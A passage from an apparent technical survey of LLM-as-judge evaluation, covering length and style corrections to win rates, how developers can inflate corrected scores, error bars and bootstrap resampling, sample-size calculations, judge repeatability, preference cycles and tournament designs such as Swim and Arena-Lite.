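None of the four instructions raised a corrected score above the model's default. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the corrected scores by changing length or markdown (the plain-text notation for headings, bold text and lists), but that is a strong claim to base on 12 trials with simple instructions. The correction also reversed Llama's nine-point gain from adding detail, leaving the detailed version about two points behind the default. If some of that detail was useful, the correction penalized it too heavily.

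Li and colleagues also compared their rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's on hard English prompts. By their Kendall correlations, the two rankings ordered 12 of the 190 pairs of models differently when neither had style control, 14 when only Chatbot Arena's did, and 6 when both did. The fall from 12 to 6 supports the method, but the same regression adjusted both rankings, so a shared mistake could also make them more alike.

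### WildBench's length margin

WildBench uses a simpler rule that requires no regression. It changes a slight win to a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. A large win still counts, regardless of the length difference. The rule requires a graded scale, because with only wins and losses it would have to change either every win by a much longer answer to a tie or none of them.

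Suppose a candidate has 10 large wins, 40 slight wins, 10 ties, 30 slight losses and 10 large losses on 100 prompts. Its reward is +0.05. If the preferred answer was more than K characters longer in 20 of the slight wins and 5 of the slight losses, those 25 results become ties. The reward then falls to −0.025, which puts the candidate behind the baseline.

An evaluator can see which verdicts the rule changed and can score each candidate independently of the others. But the rule corrects only one kind of error, where a preference for length turns a true tie into a slight win. It does nothing when the same preference turns a slight loss into a tie or a slight win into a large one. A fixed margin is also crude, since 500 extra characters add little to a long essay but could double a short answer.

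Lin and colleagues tried no margin and margins of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, and chose 500 because it agreed best with human judgements. Averaged over the three baselines, the margin raised the Pearson correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.973 to 0.976, and it lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.978 to 0.974. Lin and colleagues also argue that WildBench resists length bias because Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write answers of similar length but rank 33rd and 5th. This shows that quality matters, but a judge that rewards quality could still favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. A better reason to use the margin is that users can set its size, K, to suit their own preference for short answers.

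### What a corrected win rate means

An ordinary win rate summarizes comparisons that took place, while a length-controlled or style-controlled win rate predicts how often the candidate would win if its answers had a different length or style. Users will still receive the answers in their original length and style.

A length correction can remove credit for real quality when useful content makes an answer longer. Suppose that on half of the prompts a candidate writes the same amount as the baseline and wins 50% of the time. On the other half it writes more and wins 80% of the time, so its overall win rate is 65%. A length correction would lower this to about 50%. That is right if the judge was impressed by padding, but wrong if the longer answers won because, for example, their scripts handled subfolders that the baseline ignored. The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so a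 regression that uses only these data cannot distinguish them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

Asking a model to change its length gives a rough check on the prediction. In Li and colleagues' test of style control, correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's default score from 23.1% to 33.2%. When asked for detail, the model wrote answers of nearly the baseline's average length, but its uncorrected score was only 25.6%. The two figures needn't match, because style control also equalises formatting, and answers with similar average lengths can still differ in length on individual prompts. Still, making GPT-3.5 Turbo write longer answers probably won't raise its score by the ten points that correction added.

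Evaluators also have to decide whether to remove all of the judge's length preference or only the part that people don't share. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because the human judges in their data had a similar preference. They added a correction when models began to exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. *PRIMEAPE* measures length bias relative to human judgements, which suits an evaluator who wants to predict what people will choose, while setting the length term to zero is better for finding out which model has better content.

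### Style bias in newer judges

Some judges released in 2024 and 2025 still favour length, but others don't. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. To test formatting, Soumik compared markdown with plain prose of the same content.

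| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When Soumik instead cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. This suggests that padding and useful detail affect judges differently, and a word count does not separate the two. For Claude Sonnet 4, correcting only for length would leave the larger bias in place. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these judges favor formatting more than people do.

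Length bias also varies by judge and language. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by about 10 to 11 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less. When people called a tie and the judge named a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A single length effect estimated from several languages would therefore correct some languages too much and others too little.

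Judges may also respond to how informative an answer looks. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. Informative answers are usually longer, but shortening them would not make the judge check the image.

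Style bias does not always spoil a ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt tested five judges on questions with known answers and found that correcting for style had little effect on how well the rankings matched the models' accuracy. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so judges relied on superficial cues. Even these pairs helped show which models were more accurate, so removing every effect of appearance could discard useful information. *Style Outweighs Substance*, however, reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. The two results are compatible because a judge may recognise correct answers to factual questions but assess other qualities poorly.

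### Gaming the corrections

Correcting for length changes how developers can inflate a win rate. If a candidate's worst answers are also its shortest, AlpacaEval's regression can wrongly attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tested this with deliberately altered GPT-4 answers whose ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty on φ and 12.2% with it, so the penalty removed only part of the unearned gain. Publishing the uncorrected win rate and the average length beside the corrected rate would make such cases easier to notice.

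A developer can also raise a model's length-controlled win rate without tampering with any answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length it requested from one version of Llama 3 8B, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That difference is large enough to change a model's place on a leaderboard.

Style control doesn't prevent gaming through features it doesn't measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, after noticing that newer models on Chatbot Arena were more emotionally expressive. They caution that a positive tone may go together with real quality. Like the length correction, each added control makes one kind of gaming harder but risks removing credit for something users value.

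*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in the prompt. The judge can then treat length as part of the task, and the evaluator compares answers the models actually wrote at that length. This works best when the user has a length in mind, as with a 200-word summary. For a request like the image-deleting script, any limit would be arbitrary, and a tight one could lead the model to leave out the code that makes the script safe to run.

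## Error bars and sample size

A win rate, whether or not it is corrected for style, is an estimate from one set of prompts, one set of answers and usually one run of the judge. Its standard error measures how much it would typically vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the evaluation. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

### Where the variation comes from

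A different sample of prompts might contain more coding tasks and fewer essays. The candidate and the baseline both generate text partly at random, so either could produce a working image-deleting script on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The judge may also give a different verdict when it grades the same pair of answers again.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on a prompt into x, the average it would have over many repeats, and a random error with variance σ². The variance of the average score over n independent prompts is then

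(variance of x between prompts + average σ²) / n.

The usual confidence interval uses the spread of scores across prompts. That spread includes random variation in the answers and the judge as well as variation from the choice of prompts, so the interval accounts for all three even if the evaluator ran everything once. It can't show how much each source contributes, and it misses anything that shifts the scores on many prompts in the same direction.

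| Source of variation | Does an interval from resampling prompts cover it? |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes, for prompts like those in the benchmark |
| Candidate's sampled answers | Yes |
| Baseline's sampled answers | Yes, but all candidates face the same answers, so their errors are correlated |
| Judge's variation between runs | Yes, if independent from prompt to prompt |
| Choice of judge and instructions | No |

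Whether the error bar should include variation from the choice of prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the broader population of similar questions. The usual interval suits the broader population. It is too wide for the fixed questions because it includes variation from sampling questions. The evaluator needs repeated runs on the same questions to measure the remaining variation.

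### Why the baseline has no error bar

On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, Li and colleagues give the baseline, the March 2023 GPT-4, a score of 50 with an interval of −0.0/+0.0. Claude 3 Sonnet, just below it, scores 46.8 with an interval of −2.1/+2.2. GPT-4's interval has zero width because the scoring code resets the baseline to the same rating every time it recalculates the other models' ratings, not because GPT-4's score is more precise.

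If the code fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's rating instead, Sonnet would have no error bar and GPT-4 would have one. The uncertainty is in the gap between the two models, and by convention the candidate's error bar shows all of it. A reader can therefore test whether a candidate differs from the baseline just by checking whether the candidate's interval includes 50. If an evaluator sampled a second set of answers from the baseline and compared it with the first on 500 prompts, the score would probably not be exactly 50. Without ties, its standard error would be 2.2 points.

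### Rows, judgements and prompts

Many leaderboards calculate intervals with a bootstrap. The software draws items from the data at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original data, then recalculates the score. It repeats this many times and calculates the interval from the spread of the scores. The interval depends on what counts as one item.

The published code for Arena-Hard v0.1 triples the large wins and losses before it draws, so the bootstrap treats three copies of one judgement as separate results. Model X from the earlier example, whose weighted win rate, p, is 105/170, or 0.618, shows the effect. As before, y is the share of a win that a judgement represents and w is its weight. If the 100 judgements are independent, the standard errors are approximately

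resampling rows: √(sum of w(y − p)²) / sum of w

resampling judgements: √(sum of w²(y − p)²) / sum of w.

The weight is squared in the second formula because all three copies of a large result enter or leave the sample together.

| Grade | Judgements | w | y − p | Sum of w(y − p)² | Sum of w²(y − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large win | 30 | 3 | 0.382 | 13.16 | 39.47 |
| Small win | 10 | 1 | 0.382 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
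| Tie | 10 | 1 | −0.118 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Small loss | 45 | 1 | −0.618 | 17.17 | 17.17 |
| Large loss | 5 | 3 | −0.618 | 5.72 | 17.17 |
| Total | 100 | | | 37.65 | 75.41 |

Resampling rows gives a standard error of √37.65/170, or 3.6 points, while resampling judgements gives √75.41/170, or 5.1 points. The smaller figure would be right if X had about twice as many judgements. The code's other duplication, which splits ties into half-wins, doesn't distort the standard error because it happens after each draw.

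The leaderboard's intervals are consistent with this reading of the code. With X's proportions and the benchmark's 1,000 judgements per model, resampling rows would give an interval of about ±2.2 points, close to Claude 3 Sonnet's, while resampling judgements would give ±3.2. The check is rough because Sonnet's mix of grades probably differs from X's.

Even a standard error of 5.1 points is too small if the 100 judgements are 50 prompts judged in both orders. The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same two answers, so they usually lean the same way. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction for groups of questions from the same subject, and it works equally well for two orders. It multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With m = 2 and r = 0.5, X's standard error rises to 6.3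 points. If the two verdicts always agree, it is 7.2, twice the figure from resampling rows.

Resampling whole prompts, with both orders and all copies kept together, accounts for this without an estimate of r. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how judges respond to rewording, resamples this way, and its software will not run unless the user specifies the resampling unit. The correlation can also be negative. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every prompt one win and one loss, so resampling prompts would produce an interval of zero width around 50%.

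A narrow interval does not prove that a judge is good. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes using the average width of the models' intervals to measure a judge's consistency, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would get a perfect score on that measure.

Prompts can come in groups too. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard v0.1 by drawing two prompts from each of 250 topics, so an evaluator who wants to generalise to new topics should resample whole topics. The effect of grouping on error bars varies greatly. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampled groups of six related comparisons, which made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but never changed the order of the four models. Miller found that allowing for groups nearly doubled the standard error on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and tripled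 it on questions that shared reading passages.

A collapsed win rate or linear score doesn't require a bootstrap. To get the standard error, the evaluator can average the results from the two orders for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of prompts. The bootstrap is more useful for the weighted win rate, whose denominator varies between samples, and for style-corrected scores.

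### Comparing two candidates

Suppose we compare candidates A and B separately with the baseline on the same 500 prompts, and combine the results from the two response orders into one win or loss per prompt.

| | B beats the baseline | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 200 | 75 | 275 |
| A loses | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| Total | 245 | 255 | 500 |

A scores 55% and B scores 49%, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Their 95% intervals, 50.6% to 59.4% and 44.6% to 53.4%, overlap. The difference is 6 points. If the scores are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 12.2 points, which includes zero, so B could be as good as A.

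But the two candidates' scores are not independent, because some prompts suit both candidates and a bad answer from the baseline helps both. Miller recommends subtracting one candidate's score from the other's on each prompt before calculating the standard error. Here the difference is +1 on 75 prompts, −1 on 45 and 0 on 380. Its mean is 0.06 and its variance is 120/500 − 0.06², or 0.236. The standard error is √(0.236/500), or 2.2 points, and the interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3. The same data now give good evidence that A does better against this baseline.

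If the evaluator has only the separate standard errors and the correlation r between the candidates' scores, the formula is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

In the example, the correlation r is 0.52. The standard error of a difference cannot exceed SE_A + SE_B, so if two correct 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The difference may also be significant when the intervals overlap. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the gap at which two candidates' intervals stop overlapping is twice the gap needed for significance.

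Leaderboards often use the stricter rule, which counts two models as separated only if their intervals don't overlap. By this rule, Li and colleagues separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 models. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) uses the same rule to calculate the range of ranks a model could have. The rule is easier to justify there, because each user's prompt goes to only two models and most pairs of models share few prompts. On Arena-Hard, every model answers every prompt, so the paired comparison is available. The non-overlap rule is too cautious and the row-based intervals are too narrow. These errors partly offset each other, by an amount that depends on the pair.

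Pairing also works for the weighted win rate. The software draws one set of prompts, recalculates both candidates' scores on it and records the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. The gain is largest when most of the variation comes from randomness in the answers and the evaluator averages it out.

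Sharing random numbers between models can also reduce noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% on three benchmarks with answer keys. It is riskier for win rates because it can change them.

### How many prompts are enough

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs to tell two candidates apart when each is compared with a baseline. They used a sign test, which uses only the informative prompts and tests whether one candidate got the better verdict more often than chance would explain. In the example above, A got the better verdict on 75 of 120 informative prompts.

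If the better candidate is ahead on a share q of informative prompts, the number required is approximately

n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)².

The constant 1.645 gives a one-sided test a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For q = 0.55, n is 617 informative prompts. Dividing n by the share of prompts that are informative gives the total number needed. The table shows this total for the baselines with the highest and lowest shares, o3 Mini (61%) and o3 (45%).

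| Split of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 are enough to detect a 60 to 40 split but too few to detect a 55 to 45 split, even with the best baseline. Doubling the lead cuts the number of prompts needed to about a quarter.

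These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the evaluator knew in advance which candidate should be better. A two-sided test, which allows for either being better, needs 783 informative prompts instead of 617. Both figures are for a single pair. If 22 models were equally good and an evaluator ran a one-sided test on all 231 pairs, about 12 would look significant by chance. The test also measures only the judge's preferences, so more prompts would make the result more certain without correcting any bias in the judge.

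The totals use an average share of informative prompts, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge, and closely matched candidates may well have fewer. The performance gap implied by a 55 to 45 split also depends on that share. When 61% of prompts are informative, the share of all prompts on which the better candidate leads is 6.1 percentage points higher than the share on which it trails. When 45% are informative, the difference is only 4.5 points. Part of the increase from 1,012 to 1,372 therefore comes from trying to detect a smaller difference.

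A test that uses the size of each difference should need fewer prompts than the sign test. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives more weight to a prompt on which A gets +2 and B gets −2 than to one on which they get +1 and 0. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated by simulation how many prompts it needs. They selected the 143 sets with an effect of about 5% from 4,620 real sets of grade differences, repeatedly drew prompts from those 143, and found the sample size at which the test succeeded 80% of the time. With 54% of prompts informative, the test needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

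The Wilcoxon test may save fewer prompts than it appears to, because the simulation code accepts effects between 5% and 6%, while the sign test's figure assumes exactly 5%. If the code measures effects the same way and they average 5.5%, the sign test would need only about 940 prompts. The Wilcoxon test also treats the grades as equally spaced, as the linear score does, whereas the sign test uses only their order.

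Miller gives a more general formula, which works for any score that is an average over prompts. For a two-sided test with the same 80% chance of success,

n = 7.85 × (variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences) / (difference to detect)².

With the variance of 0.236 from candidates A and B, a test with 500 prompts can detect a difference of about 6 points, while detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,060 prompts. Repeating the answers and judgements and averaging the results reduces the random part of the variance. If that part were half of the total, averaging five complete repeats would reduce the number of prompts needed to detect 3 points from 2,060 to about 1,240. Miller advises against lowering the candidate's temperature to reduce variance, because this changes the model being tested and can increase the variation between prompts.

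### Repeating the judge

Judging the same answers repeatedly shows how much variation comes from the judge alone. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo three times on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers and got win rates of 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%. The leaderboard's interval for that model extends more than two percentage points on either side, so removing the judge's random variation would hardly have narrowed it.

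*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed at a rate of 4.9%, but the same models stayed in the top three and top five in every run. A bootstrap over both prompts and runs could not separate four to six of the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts, which would remain a problem even if the judge gave the same verdicts in every run.

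Other judges and closer candidates give less stable results. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The two Sonnet judges changed their own top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs. Yorke's three identical runs of GPT-4.1 ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Its rank moved because several neighbours were within about two points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges at temperature 1 and found that about 14% of verdicts changed on average. Many questions had no changes, but verdicts on a few were close to a coin toss.

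Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing the rate of changed verdicts alongside the ranking. Yorke recommends also choosing a few reasonable alternative instructions in advance and repeating each of them. In Yorke's results, when GPT-4.1 gave only a label, without reasoning first, it changed 5.6% of outcomes between runs instead of 21.2%, but the candidate's score fell by 4.1 points, a gap that repeating either version alone would not have revealed.

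Evaluators also need to check that each repeat is a new judgment. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that the service relaying requests to the judges had stored earlier responses and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats. Without a record of response identifiers, these copies would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### More prompts or more judges

Anand also estimated how much judges disagree about particular models, apart from some judges being harsher than others overall. If this disagreement has variance v, it adds v/J to the variance of a model's score, where J is the number of judges. More prompts cannot reduce this term.

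In Anand's baseline experiment, four judges compared up to 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, in both orders. The estimate of v was 0.0011. With one judge and 500 prompts, a difference would have to be at least 10.1 points to be significant. With unlimited prompts, the threshold would still be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. A second judge would reduce the 500-prompt threshold to 7.5 points.

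The exact limit is uncertain because so few judges and systems give a poor estimate of v. Anand's estimates from single orders and from newer models alone range from 0.0003 to 0.0021, which would put the limit between about 5 and 13 points. The limit also applies only to claims about judges in general, so a developer who wants to know whether GPT-4.1 prefers a new version can ignore v. Judges may also disagree less about two versions of one model than about models from different companies.

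Anand collected 53 published claims of improved win rate. The median gain was 7 points, and 37 of the gains were below the one-judge limit for a benchmark of normal size. Fewer than a quarter of the papers in the audit stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same approach to more choices, including the instructions, the temperature and the scoring method. It found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, so a published margin of two points would become about three to five.

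## How baseline win rates compare with direct rankings

More prompts and judges make a baseline win rate more precise, but the ranking still depends on the assumption that results against one opponent put the candidates in the right order. Testing that assumption requires a ranking made without a baseline.

### Three ways to rank without a baseline

A round robin of 20 models takes 190 comparisons per prompt, ten times as many as using one of the 20 as the baseline. The ranking doesn't depend on just one opponent, but adding or removing a model can still change the order of the others.

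A judge can also read several answers to a prompt and rank them all at once. For 20 answers, one call replaces the 190 comparisons needed to cover every pair, but the judge has to keep track of all 20. Position effects also become much harder to balance, because 20 answers can be shown in more than two quintillion orders, compared with two orders for a pair. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the answers are in quality. Gao and colleagues note that benchmarks seldom use this method.

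With pointwise scoring, the judge marks each answer alone and the evaluator sorts the candidates by their average marks. For 20 models, this takes 20 calls per prompt, plus one for each new model, and there is no answer order to swap. It assumes that a mark means the same thing from one answer to the next. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that human observers' scales can also differ from person to person, and from day to day for the same person, even after careful training.

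### How a consistent judge can produce a cycle

Results form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose three models answer three prompts, and the judge always prefers the better answer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. With A as the baseline, C scores 67% and B scores 33%, so the leaderboard ranks C above B even though B beats C in a direct comparison. The other two baselines also give rankings that contradict a direct comparison. B as the baseline gives the order A, B, C, although C beats A, and C as the baseline gives B, C, A, although A beats B. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

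The cycle disappears if the judge's grades are the true differences in quality. A leads B by 1 on two prompts and trails by 2 on the third, so the average margin is 0, as it is for the other two pairs. Average margins cannot form a cycle in this case, because the average of A − B plus the average of B − C equals the average of A − C.

Real grades stop at +2, which can bring the cycle back. If the qualities were 5, 3 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, a lead of four points would earn the same grade as a lead of two. On the linear score, A would then get 67% against B, B 67% against C, and C 67% against A. With the original qualities, Arena-Hard-Auto's formula reverses the cycle. Against B, A gets 2 points for two small wins and B gets 3 for one large win, so B beats A by 60% to 40%. Likewise, C beats B and A beats C.

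A baseline can also misplace candidates when there is no cycle. Suppose the judge ranks three models' answers, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on three prompts and Y, Z, X on two others. X beats each of the others on three prompts out of five and Y beats Z on all five, so the results are transitive. But with Z as the baseline, Y scores 100% and X only 60%, even though X beats Y. A baseline ranking matches the direct one only if every candidate that beats another also has a higher win rate against the baseline, which transitivity does not guarantee.

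A round robin doesn't solve this problem. Y wins 70% of its comparisons and X wins 60%, so Y comes first, even though X beats both Y and Z head to head. Y also comes first if a judge ranks all three answers at once and the ranks are averaged. If Z were removed, X would come first by either method.

### How often judges contradict themselves

The table gives the number of transitivity violations that Xu and colleagues found among AlpacaEval's 805 prompts when judging each pair in both orders. The columns headed "with ties" use their tie range of 47.5% to 52.5%. In the other columns, any preference above 50% counts as a win.

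| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie range | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (all far apart) | 32 | 2 | 172 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 48 | 10 | 181 | 2 |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 32 | 8 | 184 | 15 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 of March 2023 (all close) | 68 | 23 | 168 | 16 |

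With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, violations were most common when all three models were close. Even then, removing the tie range reduced them from 8.4% of prompts to 2.9%. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks far less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo when near-even preferences count as ties, but about equally consistent when they don't. Consistency doesn't make it a good judge, because even a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suggest that fixed biases of this kind explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low cycle counts.

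A violation that involves ties may not be a mistake. Suppose three answers deserve 10, 9 and 8 points, and the judge can't detect a difference smaller than 1.5. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the first to the third. These verdicts are reasonable given that limit, but Xu and colleagues count them as a violation.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also measures violations of transitivity. With GPT-4o as the judge, it found at least one violation in 11.7% of groups of four answers and 24.3% of groups of five. The second figure is higher partly because a group of five contains ten sets of three answers, while a group of four contains only four. Most violations involved ties, and the method recorded a tie whenever the judge gave different verdicts after the two answers were swapped. When the researchers instead added up the judge's probabilities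 from both orders and chose the most likely verdict, the figure for groups of five fell to 6.0%.

The reported rate of cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can depend heavily on what a study counts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 articles. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed cycles, depending on the judge. Yet 33% to 50% of articles had at least one cycle, and one judge reached 67% when assessing fluency. Each article's eight summaries form 56 sets of three, so even rare cycles will affect many articles.

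*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.96% of answers judged by Qwen2.5-Max were connected to others by a loop of preferences. A tie counts as a link in both directions, so one chain of near-ties can put every answer to a prompt in that total. Training a judge on data without these loops lowered its rate from 64.3% to 50.5%, but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

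Gupta and Kumar also tested whether removing cycles improves a ranking. They used an algorithm that reverses as few verdicts as possible until no cycle remains, then compared the resulting order of the eight systems with human ratings of coherence. Compared with ranking by win rate, this method put one more pair of systems in the right order when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and one fewer when the judge was GPT-4o mini. It did not change agreement with the human ratings for the other two judges. One of them, Mistral Small, put 13 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order under both methods. Its main problem was poor judgement, which removing cycles does not fix.

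### From single prompts to a whole ranking

Cycles on single prompts mostly disappear when results are averaged over prompts. Xu and colleagues ran a round robin of 20 models in which GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair twice in each order, and they found no cycle among the models' overall win rates. When they kept only one judgement per prompt, with the responses in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

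The ranking depended on the baseline even without cycles. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons with each other, but against Claude 3 Opus they scored 72% and 68% respectively. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo would therefore rank above GPT-4o.

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings put 61% of models in the same position. Counting exact matches understates how similar the rankings are, because when one model falls from fifth to tenth, the models ranked sixth to tenth each move up a place.

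Agreement with people is a more useful test. The next table shows how many of the 190 model pairs each method ordered differently from Chatbot Arena's human ranking. These counts are calculated from the published Kendall correlations.

| Method | No length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (one baseline) | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

With the length correction, the round robin raised the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%, putting four more pairs of models in the right order. The correction fixed 17 or 18 pairs with almost no extra computation. Part of the correction's gain may reflect the choice of human ranking, since Xu and colleagues used the version of Chatbot Arena that already corrects for style. The round robin's advantage may come partly from judging each pair of responses four times, while AlpacaEval judges each pair once.

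Recording the strength of each preference helped a little. The uncorrected round-robin ranking differed from the human ranking on 30 pairs when Xu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities, and on 32 when they used only wins, ties and losses.

### Cheaper tournaments

Some tournaments compare models directly but use far fewer comparisons than a round robin. Swim, a design by Xu and colleagues, adds models to the ranking one at a time. It first compares a new model with a randomly chosen opponent on every prompt and estimates the new model's strength with a Bradley-Terry model. In each later round, it pairs the new model with the opponent closest in estimated strength that it hasn't yet faced, then updates the estimate. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the ranking, so a new model joining a ranking of 20 needs only five.

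Matching models with opponents of similar strength also helps avoid saturation. Across 2,000 random selections of models for each group size, Swim's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round robin's did, and better than AlpacaEval's. The test did not include the length correction, which had mattered more than the type of tournament.

Arena-Lite, by Son and colleagues, runs a knockout tournament with a random bracket for each prompt. The judge compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance to the next round. A single bracket identifies only a winner, but hundreds of brackets with different draws give enough results to rank every competitor with a Bradley-Terry model.

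The following table compares the costs for 20 models, with each comparison judged in one order.

| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Extra calls per prompt for a 21st model |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all the answers | 1 | 1, with all 21 answers |
| Baseline from among the 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Arena-Lite | 19 | 20 for a new bracket |
| Pointwise scores | 20 | 1 |
| Swim | 65 | 5 |
| Round robin | 190 | 20 |

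A knockout needs no more comparisons than a baseline, but each comparison provides information about two candidates instead of one. With 19 candidates, a bracket has 18 matches, so each candidate plays an average of 1.9 matches per prompt, compared with one against an outside baseline. This explains why Arena-Lite also did better in a simulation where every result followed the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow cycles, so they could not have been the reason.

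Son and colleagues then ranked 19 real models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, using several judges, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The table gives the median Spearman correlations over 500 trials.

| Judge | Baseline | Arena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
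| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.089 | −0.124 |

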